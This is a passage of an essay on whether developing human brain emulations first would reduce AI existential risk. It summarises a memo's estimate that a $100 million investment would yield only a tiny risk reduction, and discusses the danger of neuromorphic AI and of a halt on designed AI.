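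The number of capable actors also affects this comparison. Salamon's example and Eth's main argument both concern an able team with time to work carefully. One licensed project might well reduce the later risk by a quarter, but an open market with hundreds of clans could increase it, even if every clan were more competent than today's AI developers. Much of the case for developing emulation first therefore supports having a small number of emulations under tight control, and gives little support to having billions.

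Another objection is that emulation research might speed up designed AI. Salamon acknowledged that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would help people build brain-like AI. Neuromorphic AI borrows parts of the brain's design without copying a particular person, and Eth and Bostrom consider it the most dangerous kind of AI. It would be harder to understand than AI built from scratch and would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits. Researchers will almost certainly learn to imitate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one, so a programme that stalled halfway might produce neuromorphic AI but no emulations.

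Wiley reports that Koene and Anders Sandberg were less worried. Researchers might be able to copy the low-level workings of neurons without discovering how the brain's algorithms produce intelligence. The memo estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring powerful AI forward by only about a day. But it describes its calculations as rough, and a much larger programme or an unexpected discovery could have a greater effect.

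The memo's main argument is that emulation will probably come too late to matter. It cites an optimistic forecast by Schons, published alongside the 2025 report, that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could come 20 to 50 years later. Even with help from a superintelligent AI, the work would take about a year or more by the memo's estimate, because neurons need months to mature before experiments can begin, and scientists would want to test the method on mice. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run more than a thousand copies of a current leading AI model, or roughly 200 copies of the larger models that might lead in 2028–2030.

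The memo argues that emulation would be useful mainly if governments halt the development of designed AI. It assumes that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that emulations take T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner then helps only if the halt collapses during the Δ months saved. The chance of that is about hΔe^(−hT), which peaks at Δ/(eT) when h is 1/T. The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the chance is at most 0.9%. It uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

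It then estimates a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and countries would agree to a halt, and assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the estimates gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million, which the memo considers poor value.

The last two inputs are little more than guesses, and the calculation leaves out any harm that emulations might do, which could include breaking a halt. A few licensed emulations might help governments use a halt well, but if the licences failed and an open market followed, each new clan that could afford a training run would be another possible builder of the AI that the halt was meant to prevent.
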